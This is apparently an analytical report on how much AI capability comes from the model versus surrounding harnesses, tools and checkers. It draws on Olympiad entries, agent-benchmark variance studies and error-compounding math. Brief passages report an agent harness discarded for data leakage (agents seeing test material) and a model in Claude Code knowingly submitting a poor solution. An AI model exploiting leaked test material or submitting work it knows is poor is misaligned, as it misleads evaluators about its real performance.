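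After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Merging the networks explains only part of that result, because DeepMind had also changed the network's internal design and the training method, and had stopped using human games. Silver and colleagues isolated the effect of merging by training separate and combined networks on the same games. Combining them raised the program's rating by about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. They attributed the gain partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to the internal representation, which had to be useful for both jobs.

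AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and no longer needed the rollouts, but the tree search stayed outside the network. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 AlphaGo, which did use search. Schiestle and Imbrie describe AlphaGo Zero as a compound system collapsed into a single model. This is true of the networks, but the whole program is still compound by their own test because its search was not learned in training.

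### Reasoning and retrieval

Chain-of-thought prompting is a clearer example of absorption. Language models solved more problems when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, so developers wrote templates that added this request to the user's question. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason this way by default, which made the template unnecessary. OpenAI reported that o1 beat its earlier models on competition mathematics, coding and science questions, and did better when given more time to reason. DeepSeek and Alibaba announced similar models in November 2024.

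Only some software that reworded questions disappeared. Tools, databases and the harness stayed outside the model. The extra computation also remained, and the operator now pays for it with each request. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, suggested that raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 could improve performance as much as raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. At those prices, the extra cost of queries would equal the $9 billion saved on training after about 64 billion queries.

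OneGen did something similar for retrieval. Ordinary retrieval relies on a separate model to make its vectors. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OneGen*, trained a language model to produce these vectors itself while writing. When it needs a document, it outputs a special token, and the network's internal vector at that point serves as the query. Software then finds the closest matches among vectors that the same model has already made for the documents. The training loss has two parts,

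$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_g \mathcal{L}_g + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_r.$$

$\mathcal{L}_g$ trains the model to predict text, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ trains it to place a query closer to relevant documents than to irrelevant ones. The two $\lambda$ values set the relative weights of these losses.

OneGen scored 1.5 points higher on average than an earlier system on four sets of questions that need one lookup, and 3.3 points higher on two sets that need several. It also doesn't need follow-up questions to be rewritten, because its query already reflects the earlier conversation. A separate retriever can't use a question like "Who is his wife?" until something rewrites it with the man's name. *KAG* (2024), which describes a larger retrieval system for professional fields, adopted OneGen's method in order to remove its separate retriever.

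The documents, the stored vectors and the software that compares them remained outside OneGen's model. Merging also created a new dependence, because retraining the model may require encoding the whole document collection again. Schiestle and Imbrie expect this trade-off more generally, with one training process perhaps being more efficient and a system of separate parts perhaps being easier to extend.

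Their last example is a safety control. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first steered finished models from outside with control vectors. They later trained a related control, called circuit breakers, into the model to interrupt the internal process that leads to a harmful answer. This greatly reduced harmful outputs with only a small loss of helpfulness. However, a control in the weights is much harder to adjust or remove than an external one, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

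### The Mathematical Olympiad as a test

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a useful check on these arguments because developers have tried very different designs on it in successive years. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems, worth 7 points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry in 2024 was a compound system. AlphaGeometry 2 included a symbolic engine, and in AlphaProof a language model proposed steps for the proof checker Lean to accept or reject. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the models solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. Together they scored 28 of 42 points.

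A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, reaching gold level, with proofs written in ordinary prose. OpenAI said, in an announcement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that its experimental model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or the internet. It credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. It had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was concentrating on reasoning in natural language. Google said its Gemini model also worked in natural language from start to finish, which rules out translation into a formal language but not every tool.

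These results are the best evidence for absorption, since the models did work that had needed a formal engine a year earlier. But OpenAI's description doesn't show that one pass through one model produced each proof. Extra computation can mean a single long chain of reasoning, or it can mean many attempts from which software picks the best, which would count as a compound system. Huang and Yang also did well that year with an openly compound design. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they reached gold level with three different commercial models by repeatedly having a model check and revise its proofs.

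In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced the first perfect scores by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote's result to a model, dots-note-3.0. But by the company's own account, reported by van Weelie (2026) in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, the developers built an internal harness around a branch of the model. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Huawei's entry was also a specialised agent, which turned each problem into a formal representation, checked intermediate results and called tools for symbolic calculation and drawing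 geometric figures, according to 钟 (2026) in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*.

Formal and symbolic tools were prominent in 2024, absent from OpenAI's 2025 entry, and back in Huawei's perfect-scoring system, so the designs did not move steadily from compound systems to single models. But the 2026 systems may not have needed their extra parts. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four leading AI systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). This informal test suggests that a contest-specific system was no longer necessary.

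Better evidence comes from tests that keep the model the same and change the software around it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares a general harness, AutoFyn, with each provider's own coding agent on the 2026 problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) adds reviewers, a shared wiki and a verifier to a model. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* tests SU-01, a much smaller model, with and without a loop in which it checks and revises its own work.

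| Model | Test | Added software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | Self-checking loop | 14 points, from 21 to 35 |
| GLM 5.2 | IMO 2026 | AutoFyn, in place of the provider's agent | 11.3 points, from 20.7 to 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IMO 2026 | AutoFyn, in place of the provider's agent | 2.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | IMO 2026 | AutoFyn, in place of the provider's agent | None, since it solved every problem either way |
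| GPT-5.6 | Lean-Eval, 304 formal problems | Reviewers, wiki and verifier | 139 problems, from 112 to 251 |

In the three AutoFyn results, the harness added less to stronger models, which looks like absorption in progress. But the size of the gain depends partly on the difficulty of the test, because a model that already has a perfect score cannot improve. On Lean-Eval, where GPT-5.6 had plenty of room to improve, extra components more than doubled the number of problems solved. Claude Fable 5 ran inside a coding agent in both conditions, so its result shows only that a second harness added nothing to the first.

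Software could not make up for everything the weaker models lacked. None of their 18 runs in the two kinds of agent solved Problem 3. Similarly, SU-01's self-checking loop raised two proofs from 1 point to 7, but the sixth problem stayed at zero. The loop still helped even though SU-01's developers had already trained the model to criticise and repair proofs. Tree search likewise continued to help AlphaGo Zero after its network had learned from the search.

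### What training leaves outside

Developers often train a model to use a component rather than to replace it. *AgentMath* notes that reasoning models such as o3 still lost accuracy on problems with complex calculations. To address this, it trains a model first on worked solutions that include code, then with reinforcement learning in which the model runs code as it reasons. The model learns when to request a calculation and what to request, but the interpreter still performs it. Cohere likewise trained its Command R models to work well with a retriever.

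*Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this kind of training to geometry. Its language model agent solved 44 of 50 past IMO geometry problems after training on 0.004% as much data as AlphaGeometry 2. The agent learned to propose useful constructions, but it still relies on a symbolic engine to verify them.

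Some functions cannot move into the model. Zaharia and colleagues explained why this is true of live data and access rights, and it is also true of permanent records. A bank needs its ledger to show exactly which payments it made, and to stay the same when the bank replaces the model. Parameters are a poor place for such a record, because training changes many of them at once and nobody can reliably look up a single entry. The model also must not be able to alter the record, particularly if an investigator may later use it to find out what the model did.

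Independent checking is harder to classify, since models can learn to find their own mistakes. A check by the same model is still useful, but it may miss an error for the same reason the model made it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports an example from Nemotron, an official entry to the 2026 contest. Nemotron's search kept proofs that panels of AI verifiers rated highly. At the deadline, the verifiers' scores totaled about 32 points, but the human graders gave the entry 30, just above the gold cutoff of 29. A slightly weaker entry could have missed gold because of a similar error that no one noticed beforehand.

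*Magenta* (2026) describes a system with a stricter rule. A solution counts as complete only if Lean accepts the formal proof and a further judge finds that this proof covers the whole written argument. The judge is needed because Lean could correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Still, Lean rejects a flawed step in the formal proof even if a language model would accept it. Developers used such checkers for the most important AI proofs of 2026.

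### Which components are likely to last?

We can sort the components by asking which ones a system would still need if its model reasoned perfectly. It would not need a template for step-by-step reasoning. It would still need live data and access rights, which have to come from outside the model. Users would also still need a checker, even though the model would not, because they would have no other way to know that its reasoning was perfect. Independent checks are therefore likely to last at least until people have some other good reason to trust the model.

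The amount of computation matters as well. A perfect reasoner could multiply large numbers unaided, but a calculator would do it with almost no computation. Merging can also reduce computation, as it did for AlphaGo's two networks, and some carmakers are training one network to drive in the hope of a similar benefit. Among the parts that a better model could replace, it will probably absorb those with automatic feedback for training first.

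| Component | What training can absorb | What is likely to stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates and fixed workflows | Most of the reasoning steps | Steps required by a law or contract |
| Retrieval | Deciding what to look for and forming the query | The documents and the permission checks |
| Tools and symbolic solvers | Deciding when to use them and how | Exact calculation, and actions in other systems |
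| Repeated sampling and search | Much of what earlier searches found | Extra attempts at problems near the model's limit |
| Checkers | Finding and repairing its own errors | A verdict that does not depend on the model |
| Memory | Deciding what to note and when to consult it | Exact records |
| Routers | Deciding how long to reason about a request | Sending easy requests to a cheaper model |

Most of the functions in the last column involve little reasoning, with search and independent checking the main exceptions. Language models could therefore take over nearly all the thinking while commercial products remain compound systems. The essential-parts claim would then be mostly wrong, even though the parts were still there. To find out whether search and independent checking are becoming less important, researchers would need to remove them from systems built on successive models and test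 those systems on problems that the best model cannot yet solve alone.

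## How much of an AI agent's performance comes from the software around the model?

A model with no harness would score close to zero on most tests of agents, so researchers swap one harness for another while keeping the model the same. They then compare the change in score with the change from swapping the model. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results ranged from no detectable difference between harnesses to an effect several times as large as the model's.

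Published scores usually mix the effect of the model with that of its harness, the software around it, so forecasters need to know how much each contributes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) chose nine agent benchmarks and found that, on only two of the nine, earlier work had tested four or more of the models in their study in the same harness. They then ran agents 21,730 times, at a cost of about $40,000. A harness can also raise a score without making the agent any better. The team had to discard the results of one customer-service harness because of data leakage, in which an agent has access to test material it should not see.

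### Splitting a score into model, harness and noise

To separate the effects, researchers run every model in every harness several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

$\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average across harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average across models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting $\mu$ and both effects, so it is large when a harness suits one model unusually well. The run-to-run noise $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run's score and its pair's average.

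Squaring each effect and adding up over all the runs gives

$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E,$$

where $SS_T$ is the total variation and the other terms are the parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and noise. The cross terms cancel because every pair has the same number of runs. Dividing each part by $SS_T$ gives its share.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small data set for a worked example. It covers three models, each run in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well agents fix real software bugs. The minimal harness added every step to the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, retried failed calls and returned clearer error messages. The full harness also checked each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier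 state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GPT-5.4 solved 64 tasks in its first run in the full harness. In the order of the formula, that score breaks down as

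$$58.1 + 0.9 + 5.1 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 64.0.$$

GPT-5.4 was slightly better than the average model, the full harness was much better than the average harness, the two suited each other slightly less well than usual, and the run was a little lucky. The same calculation for all 18 runs gives these totals:

| Component | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.1 | 2.9% |
| Harness | 300.1 | 86.8% |
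| Interaction | 32.6 | 9.4% |
| Run-to-run noise | 3.0 | 0.9% |

The harness accounts for 87% of the differences between these scores, not 87% of the agents' success. Even in the minimal harness, the models solved more than half the tasks. The shares also depend on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues compared. They chose models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, from 44.6 to 45.4, and deliberately built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate.

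Zhang and colleagues compare the effects of the harness and the model as a ratio. They divide the average variance of each model's scores across harnesses by the average variance of each harness's scores across models, and get 7.8. The interaction between harness and model adds to both averages, so the ratio is above 1 only when the harness alone accounts for more variance than the model alone.

### Evidence that the harness matters little

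METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports their ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, evaluators time people on many tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve such as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time people take, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, an agent with a horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself may need much more or much less time than that.

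Most of METR's measurements use one of two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has copies of the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. Many people suspected that measurements made with these harnesses understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into tuning Claude Code and Codex for their own models. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

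METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results that imitate repeating the test. Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate.

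METR's transcripts suggest one reason why the commercial harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, improved performance so little. Both are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The harnesses could still make a moderate difference. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, and its author judged only that using it would not produce a gain of more than twofold.

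Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, at a cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2, a general harness that gives the model only a command line. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found a range of 0.451 across models and 0.087 across harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model range was 5.2 times as large. But the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5 nano, a very small model that a good harness would not be expected to make competitive with them.

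*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found small differences in accuracy. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved a given model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

### Evidence that it matters a lot

*How good is your harness?*, an analysis presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared models and harnesses (the software around the model) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Choosing the best harness improved performance about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others.

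Changing the harness also changed scores substantially in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA's questions for general assistants require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three harnesses. The first was ReAct. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly in the planner-actor-rater harness and 56% in ReAct.

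Two features of the experiment make that gap hard to interpret. A fault in how Anthropic's interface and its software library exchanged data stopped some runs, mostly in the two harnesses with planning. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool, and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. The model mattered even more in the same experiment. On the easier level, in the harness that plans first, GPT-5.5 answered 85% of questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 23%.

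*DeltaScience* (2026) has a cleaner comparison. The benchmark, from a team based mainly in Beijing, contains 65 tasks, each a step from real scientific or industrial research, such as reconstructing the boundary of a plasma in a fusion reactor. The team ran 11 pairs of model and harness five times on each task. Only one model, HY4, ran in two harnesses. On a 100-point scale, it scored 11.0 points higher in DSH than in CodeBuddy (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Swapping the model within one harness changed the score less. HY4 scored 6.0 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DSH, and 5.1 points above its own smaller version in CodeBuddy.

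Timeouts account for some of the 11 points, since HY4 ran out of time more often in CodeBuddy. Among runs that finished normally, DSH still led by 8.6 points. The comparison with the effect of swapping models is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the model swaps reach up to 10.5 and 9.7 points. The team also had few models to compare within one harness, and those were fairly similar. The highest-scoring combination of model and harness in the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, scored 61.3, against 38.3 for HY4 in its better harness. The effects of model and harness can't be separated in that gap, because HY4 never ran in Codex.

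### A medical test with every model in every harness

Wang and colleagues designed MedicalHarness, released in October 2026, to avoid such gaps. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 107 tasks three times, making 8,025 runs in total. They served all the models from the same local system and gave each run an hour.

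The tasks fall into four groups. In 32 of them, the agent chooses medical calculators, such as risk scores, and finds the right inputs in a patient's record. In another 23, it has to find one fact, such as a dose, in a history of 70 to 100 conversations that is too long for the context window. A further 28 involve longer data work, such as finding every clinical trial a patient is eligible for. The last 24 take place in a browser, where the agent might resolve an insurance denial by moving between a hospital's records, an insurer's site and a fax service.

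On average across the four groups, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and for 40% in the search through long histories, where they mattered most. For example, GPT-OSS-120B found 36% of the facts when run in ZeroClaw and 80% when run in Claude Code. In the long data tasks, which agents rarely completed, noise accounted for 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model did.

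No harness was best for every model or group of tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the best harness with the runner-up for each of the 20 combinations of model and task group. The gap was statistically clear in only two, both for Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B. A hospital that chose a harness based on another hospital's results with a different model could easily choose the wrong one.

In the two groups of tasks that require a definite answer, the harness mostly affected whether the agent gave an answer at all, with little effect on the answer's quality. The share of runs with an answer varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses, but on the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Agents commonly failed to answer because they ran out of time. With the model Qwen3.6, for example, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the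 calculation tasks.

Wang and colleagues then built a simple harness and switched off one function at a time. Summarising old steps was essential for long browser tasks. Without it, the history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts by Qwen3.6, and the model's success rate fell by 39 percentage points, from 44%. However, the researchers had set that limit below the models' normal context windows. The commercial harnesses, which used normal windows, summarised old steps in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising can explain little of the difference between them.

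A planning tool helped GPT-OSS-120B on browser tasks but made no difference to how well Qwen3.6 did. With a plan on display, GPT-OSS-120B typically took 176 turns on a task. Without the plan, it typically stopped after 63, and its success rate fell from 18% to almost zero. Hiding the tools behind a search function is meant to save context, but Qwen3.6 then used three times as many tokens to reach the same score on the calculation tasks. It found the right tool but called it by name, which the harness rejected.

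The experiment covers models of moderate size and none of the leading commercial ones. Scores were low on some tasks that matter for medicine. On the calculation tasks, which give partial credit, none of the three models with full published results averaged above 0.16 out of 1 in any harness. Changing the harness raised or lowered these agents' scores but did not make any of them usable on those tasks.

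### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because a harness's share of the variation depends on how much else varies, so it shrinks when researchers compare very unequal models. If Zhang and colleagues' three models had been spread evenly over 45 points, the range in Shi and colleagues' study, and nothing else had changed, the model's share would have been about 95% and the harness's less than 5%. But the models would still have solved 10 more tasks in every hundred with the full harness than with the minimal one.

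MedicalHarness tests this explanation with real data. When Wang and colleagues compared all five models on the long patient histories, harness variance was 0.64 times model variance. With only the three main models, whose results were closer together, the ratio rose to 1.45. In the other three groups of tasks, the model remained the larger influence even with only those three models.

Results from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their benchmarks, support the same conclusion. The team ran nine models on these tasks, each in two harnesses. Across all nine, the variance between harnesses was about 7% of the variance between models. Among the best three, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about 35%. The figure is higher for these three partly because they differ less from each other and partly because the harness made more difference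 to them than to the other models. These percentages are rough because each pair of model and harness attempted each task only once.

METR compared harnesses for one model at a time, so differences between models cannot explain its result. The result depends on how much the harnesses differ. METR compared competent general harnesses with competent commercial ones, while Zhang and colleagues included one that few companies would sell, with no retries and no way to shorten its history.

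| Study | Models compared | Harnesses compared | Change from harness | Change from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Two, one at a time | General and commercial | Not significant | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, 54 benchmarks | Eight, strong to very small | General and commercial | 8.7 points | 45.1 points |
| Vats and Golev | Two | Three open-source products | 0 to 8 points | Not given |
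| Zhang and colleagues | Three, nearly equal | Bare to elaborate | 8.5 to 13.0 points | 2.5 to 5.0 points |
| *DeltaScience* | Similar pairs | Two products | 11.0 points | 5.1 to 6.0 points |
| Starace | Five, strong to small | Three, one with different tools | 6 to 28 points on harder questions | Up to 62 points on easier ones |

Together, the two explanations account for most of the table, but not for DeltaScience, where two finished products differed by 11 points. The kind of task probably matters as well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks, including those of Kapoor and colleagues. When it pooled Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks, it found that the choice of model and the choice of harness were about equally likely to be the larger source of variation. It also estimated how well a ranking of models holds when the harness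 changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.85 for a test of reproducing published research and 0.15 for a test of using websites. These estimates are very uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The estimate for using websites could be anything from almost zero to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the harness often altered which tasks an agent solved without altering its overall score much. Two harnesses with equal average scores may therefore have different weaknesses, so a company that cares about one kind of task would need to test both on that kind of task.

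For a forecaster, the most useful figure is how many points a model's score changes between harnesses people would realistically use. On this evidence, the change is usually between zero and about 10 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar models but much less than the difference between a leading model and a small one.

### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

If training teaches models to do what a harness does, stronger models should gain less from an elaborate one. The Olympiad results for AutoFyn showed this pattern, and Starace predicted it for GAIA. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as the models got stronger, from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, excluding faulty runs. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may need little help with questions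 that are easy for it and still benefit from a harness on those near its limit, as GPT-5.6 did with formal mathematics problems on Lean-Eval.

Starace had also switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. This could have widened the gaps, because a reasoning model may already do the planning that a harness prompts for. Until the experiment is repeated with reasoning switched on, it isn't strong evidence against absorption.

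On Harbor-Index, the strongest models gained the most from running in their makers' harnesses instead of Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Three of the weaker models did slightly worse in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. The strongest models may have gained more because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop their models and harnesses together, rather than because those models are more capable. The weaker models were running in another company's product. A better model could also make more use of tools for images and web pages, which Terminus-2 lacks.

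Zhang and colleagues argue that no improvement in models will remove the need for a good harness. A model receives only the context that the harness gives it, so it cannot use a fact or correct an error that the harness leaves out. This is true, but it doesn't show that the harness must be elaborate. A simple loop can pass every result and error message back to the model and let the model decide how to recover. METR's ReAct works this way and did as well as Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also cite the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

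These results are consistent with a future in which harnesses remain necessary but do less of the planning. They don't show how soon that would happen, because no experiment here tests the same harnesses with several generations of models with reasoning switched on.

### What the choice costs

Harnesses differ more in cost than in accuracy. In Vats and Golev's test, pass rates for each model stayed within 8 points across harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also failed in a characteristic way with both models. One, for instance, often got stuck in idle loops, which wasted money and kept developers waiting.

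On Harbor-Index, GLM 5.2 solved 8.5% of the tasks in Claude Code for $205 and 9.8% in Terminus-2 for $52. Some of the difference in cost may come from the service that supplied the model, which reused little of the earlier context and so charged more for Claude Code's long prompts. Starace found that a correct answer to the harder GAIA questions cost between $0.23 and $1.20, a 5.2-fold range, but this covers different models as well as different harnesses. On the easier questions in ReAct, Claude Sonnet cost $0.44 per correct answer and the more expensive Opus cost $0.24, because Sonnet used more tokens and made more mistakes.

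More software around the model does not necessarily make an agent more expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues' improved harness used 70 million tokens across the three models, compared with 82 million for the full harness and 109 million for the minimal one. It also solved more tasks than the minimal harness.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) compared compound systems with single models on three tasks. In the first, a small vision model on a drone looked for objects in every frame of video, and a larger model on a server checked some of the frames. In the second, the system searched for relevant passages, then a router sent easy questions to a small language model and hard ones to a larger one. In the third, a small model answered each school-level mathematics problem four times, and the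 system took a majority vote.

| Task | Accuracy | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in drone video | 3.3 points lower | 60% lower | 71% lower |
| Question answering | 2.5 points lower | 21% lower | 27% lower |
| School mathematics | 4 points lower | 41% lower | 43% lower |

The mathematics system matched the accuracy of the larger model, GPT-4o-mini, when it took eight samples instead of four, but this would have roughly doubled the cost and eliminated the saving. At 16 samples accuracy fell slightly, because common wrong answers began to win the vote. Gravara and colleagues used small and fairly old language models, so their exact savings are a poor guide to what a company would save at current prices. In their results, the saving came with a loss of 2.5 to 4 points of accuracy, which may be acceptable for tagging drone footage but not for checking prescriptions.

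### What these comparisons leave out

The harnesses in these studies contain general-purpose parts, such as a command line, a browser, a search tool and a way to shorten the history. None of the experiments adds a symbolic solver to an agent or removes one, and none involves a separately trained world model. A small difference between Codex and Triframe is therefore not evidence about whether AlphaGeometry could manage without its geometry engine. The essential-parts claim isn't supported by a large difference between two harnesses either, since the language model does nearly all the thinking in both. The results are also little help in estimating what a robot would gain from a world model, since most of the tasks take place entirely on a computer.

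DeltaScience comes closest to testing a specialised component. In eleven of its tasks, the agent must plan the synthesis of a molecule with chemistry software. HY4 scored 12.7 on these tasks in DSH and zero in CodeBuddy, which could not operate the software properly. The harness can therefore determine whether a model benefits from a specialised tool at all. To measure how much the tool itself contributes, the team would have had to run DSH without the chemistry software.

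Zhang and colleagues' results provide a little evidence that checking helps. The average score rose from 58.0% with their improved harness to 63.2% with their full harness. In the agents' logs, most of the additional successes came from catching failed edits, tests that had not actually run, and repairs that broke something else. Many of those checks relied on the same model that had made the mistake.

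## When do checkers and solvers make a system more reliable than its model?

A checker makes a system more reliable if it catches mistakes the model would otherwise leave in its work and the model can do better on another attempt. A short calculation shows how large the gain in reliability can be, starting from LeCun's argument that a language model's errors compound.

### The compounding-error argument

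A language model writes one token at a time. LeCun assumes that each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, that these probabilities are independent, and that the model never gets back on course. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P = (1 - e)^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time.

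LeCun's algebra is sound, so the replies to him concern his assumptions. Many token choices hardly matter, because a writer can word the same sentence in several ways. The error rate also falls as models improve, and at 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. The most important reply is that models can recover from mistakes, so LeCun's formula applies only to the mistakes that go uncorrected. To succeed half the time at a 300-step task without correcting any mistakes, an agent would have to get almost 99.8% of the steps right. Coding agents do complete tasks of that length, but they don't need to be that accurate because they can read an error message and fix what caused it.

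### What a checker adds

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability $p$. A checker catches a share $c$ of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. After each rejection the model tries again, until the checker accepts something. On any attempt, the checker accepts a right step with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)(1-c)$, so the step it finally accepts is right with probability

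$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If the model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.9$ and the checker catches a share $c = 0.9$ of its errors, an accepted step is right with probability $q = 0.989$, and 20 steps in a row succeed 80% of the time. The model needs about 22 attempts to get through the 20 steps, so the retries add little work. If the checker catches only half the errors, the success rate falls to 34%.

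| Checking after each step | Accepted steps that are right | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| Catches half the errors | 94.7% | 34% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 98.9% | 80% |
| Two independent checkers, each catching 90% | 99.9% | 98% |

False alarms reduce reliability less than missed errors do. If the checker that catches 90% of errors also rejects a fifth of correct steps, success over 20 steps drops only from 80% to 76%, though the model needs about 27 attempts to complete them. Checking only the finished work reduces reliability more. If the checker raises no false alarms but the model must redo all the work whenever it finds an error, 58% of the accepted work is correct, and each acceptance takes nearly five complete runs on average.

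A solver helps in a different way, by doing some of the steps instead of the model. If exact software does ten of the 20 steps, as AlphaGeometry's engine does the deductions, the model can go wrong at only ten steps, and the success rate rises from 12% to 35%. This assumes the model gives the software the right inputs. A program that calculates an insulin dose by a fixed formula will produce the wrong dose if it receives the wrong glucose reading.

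### When errors are not independent

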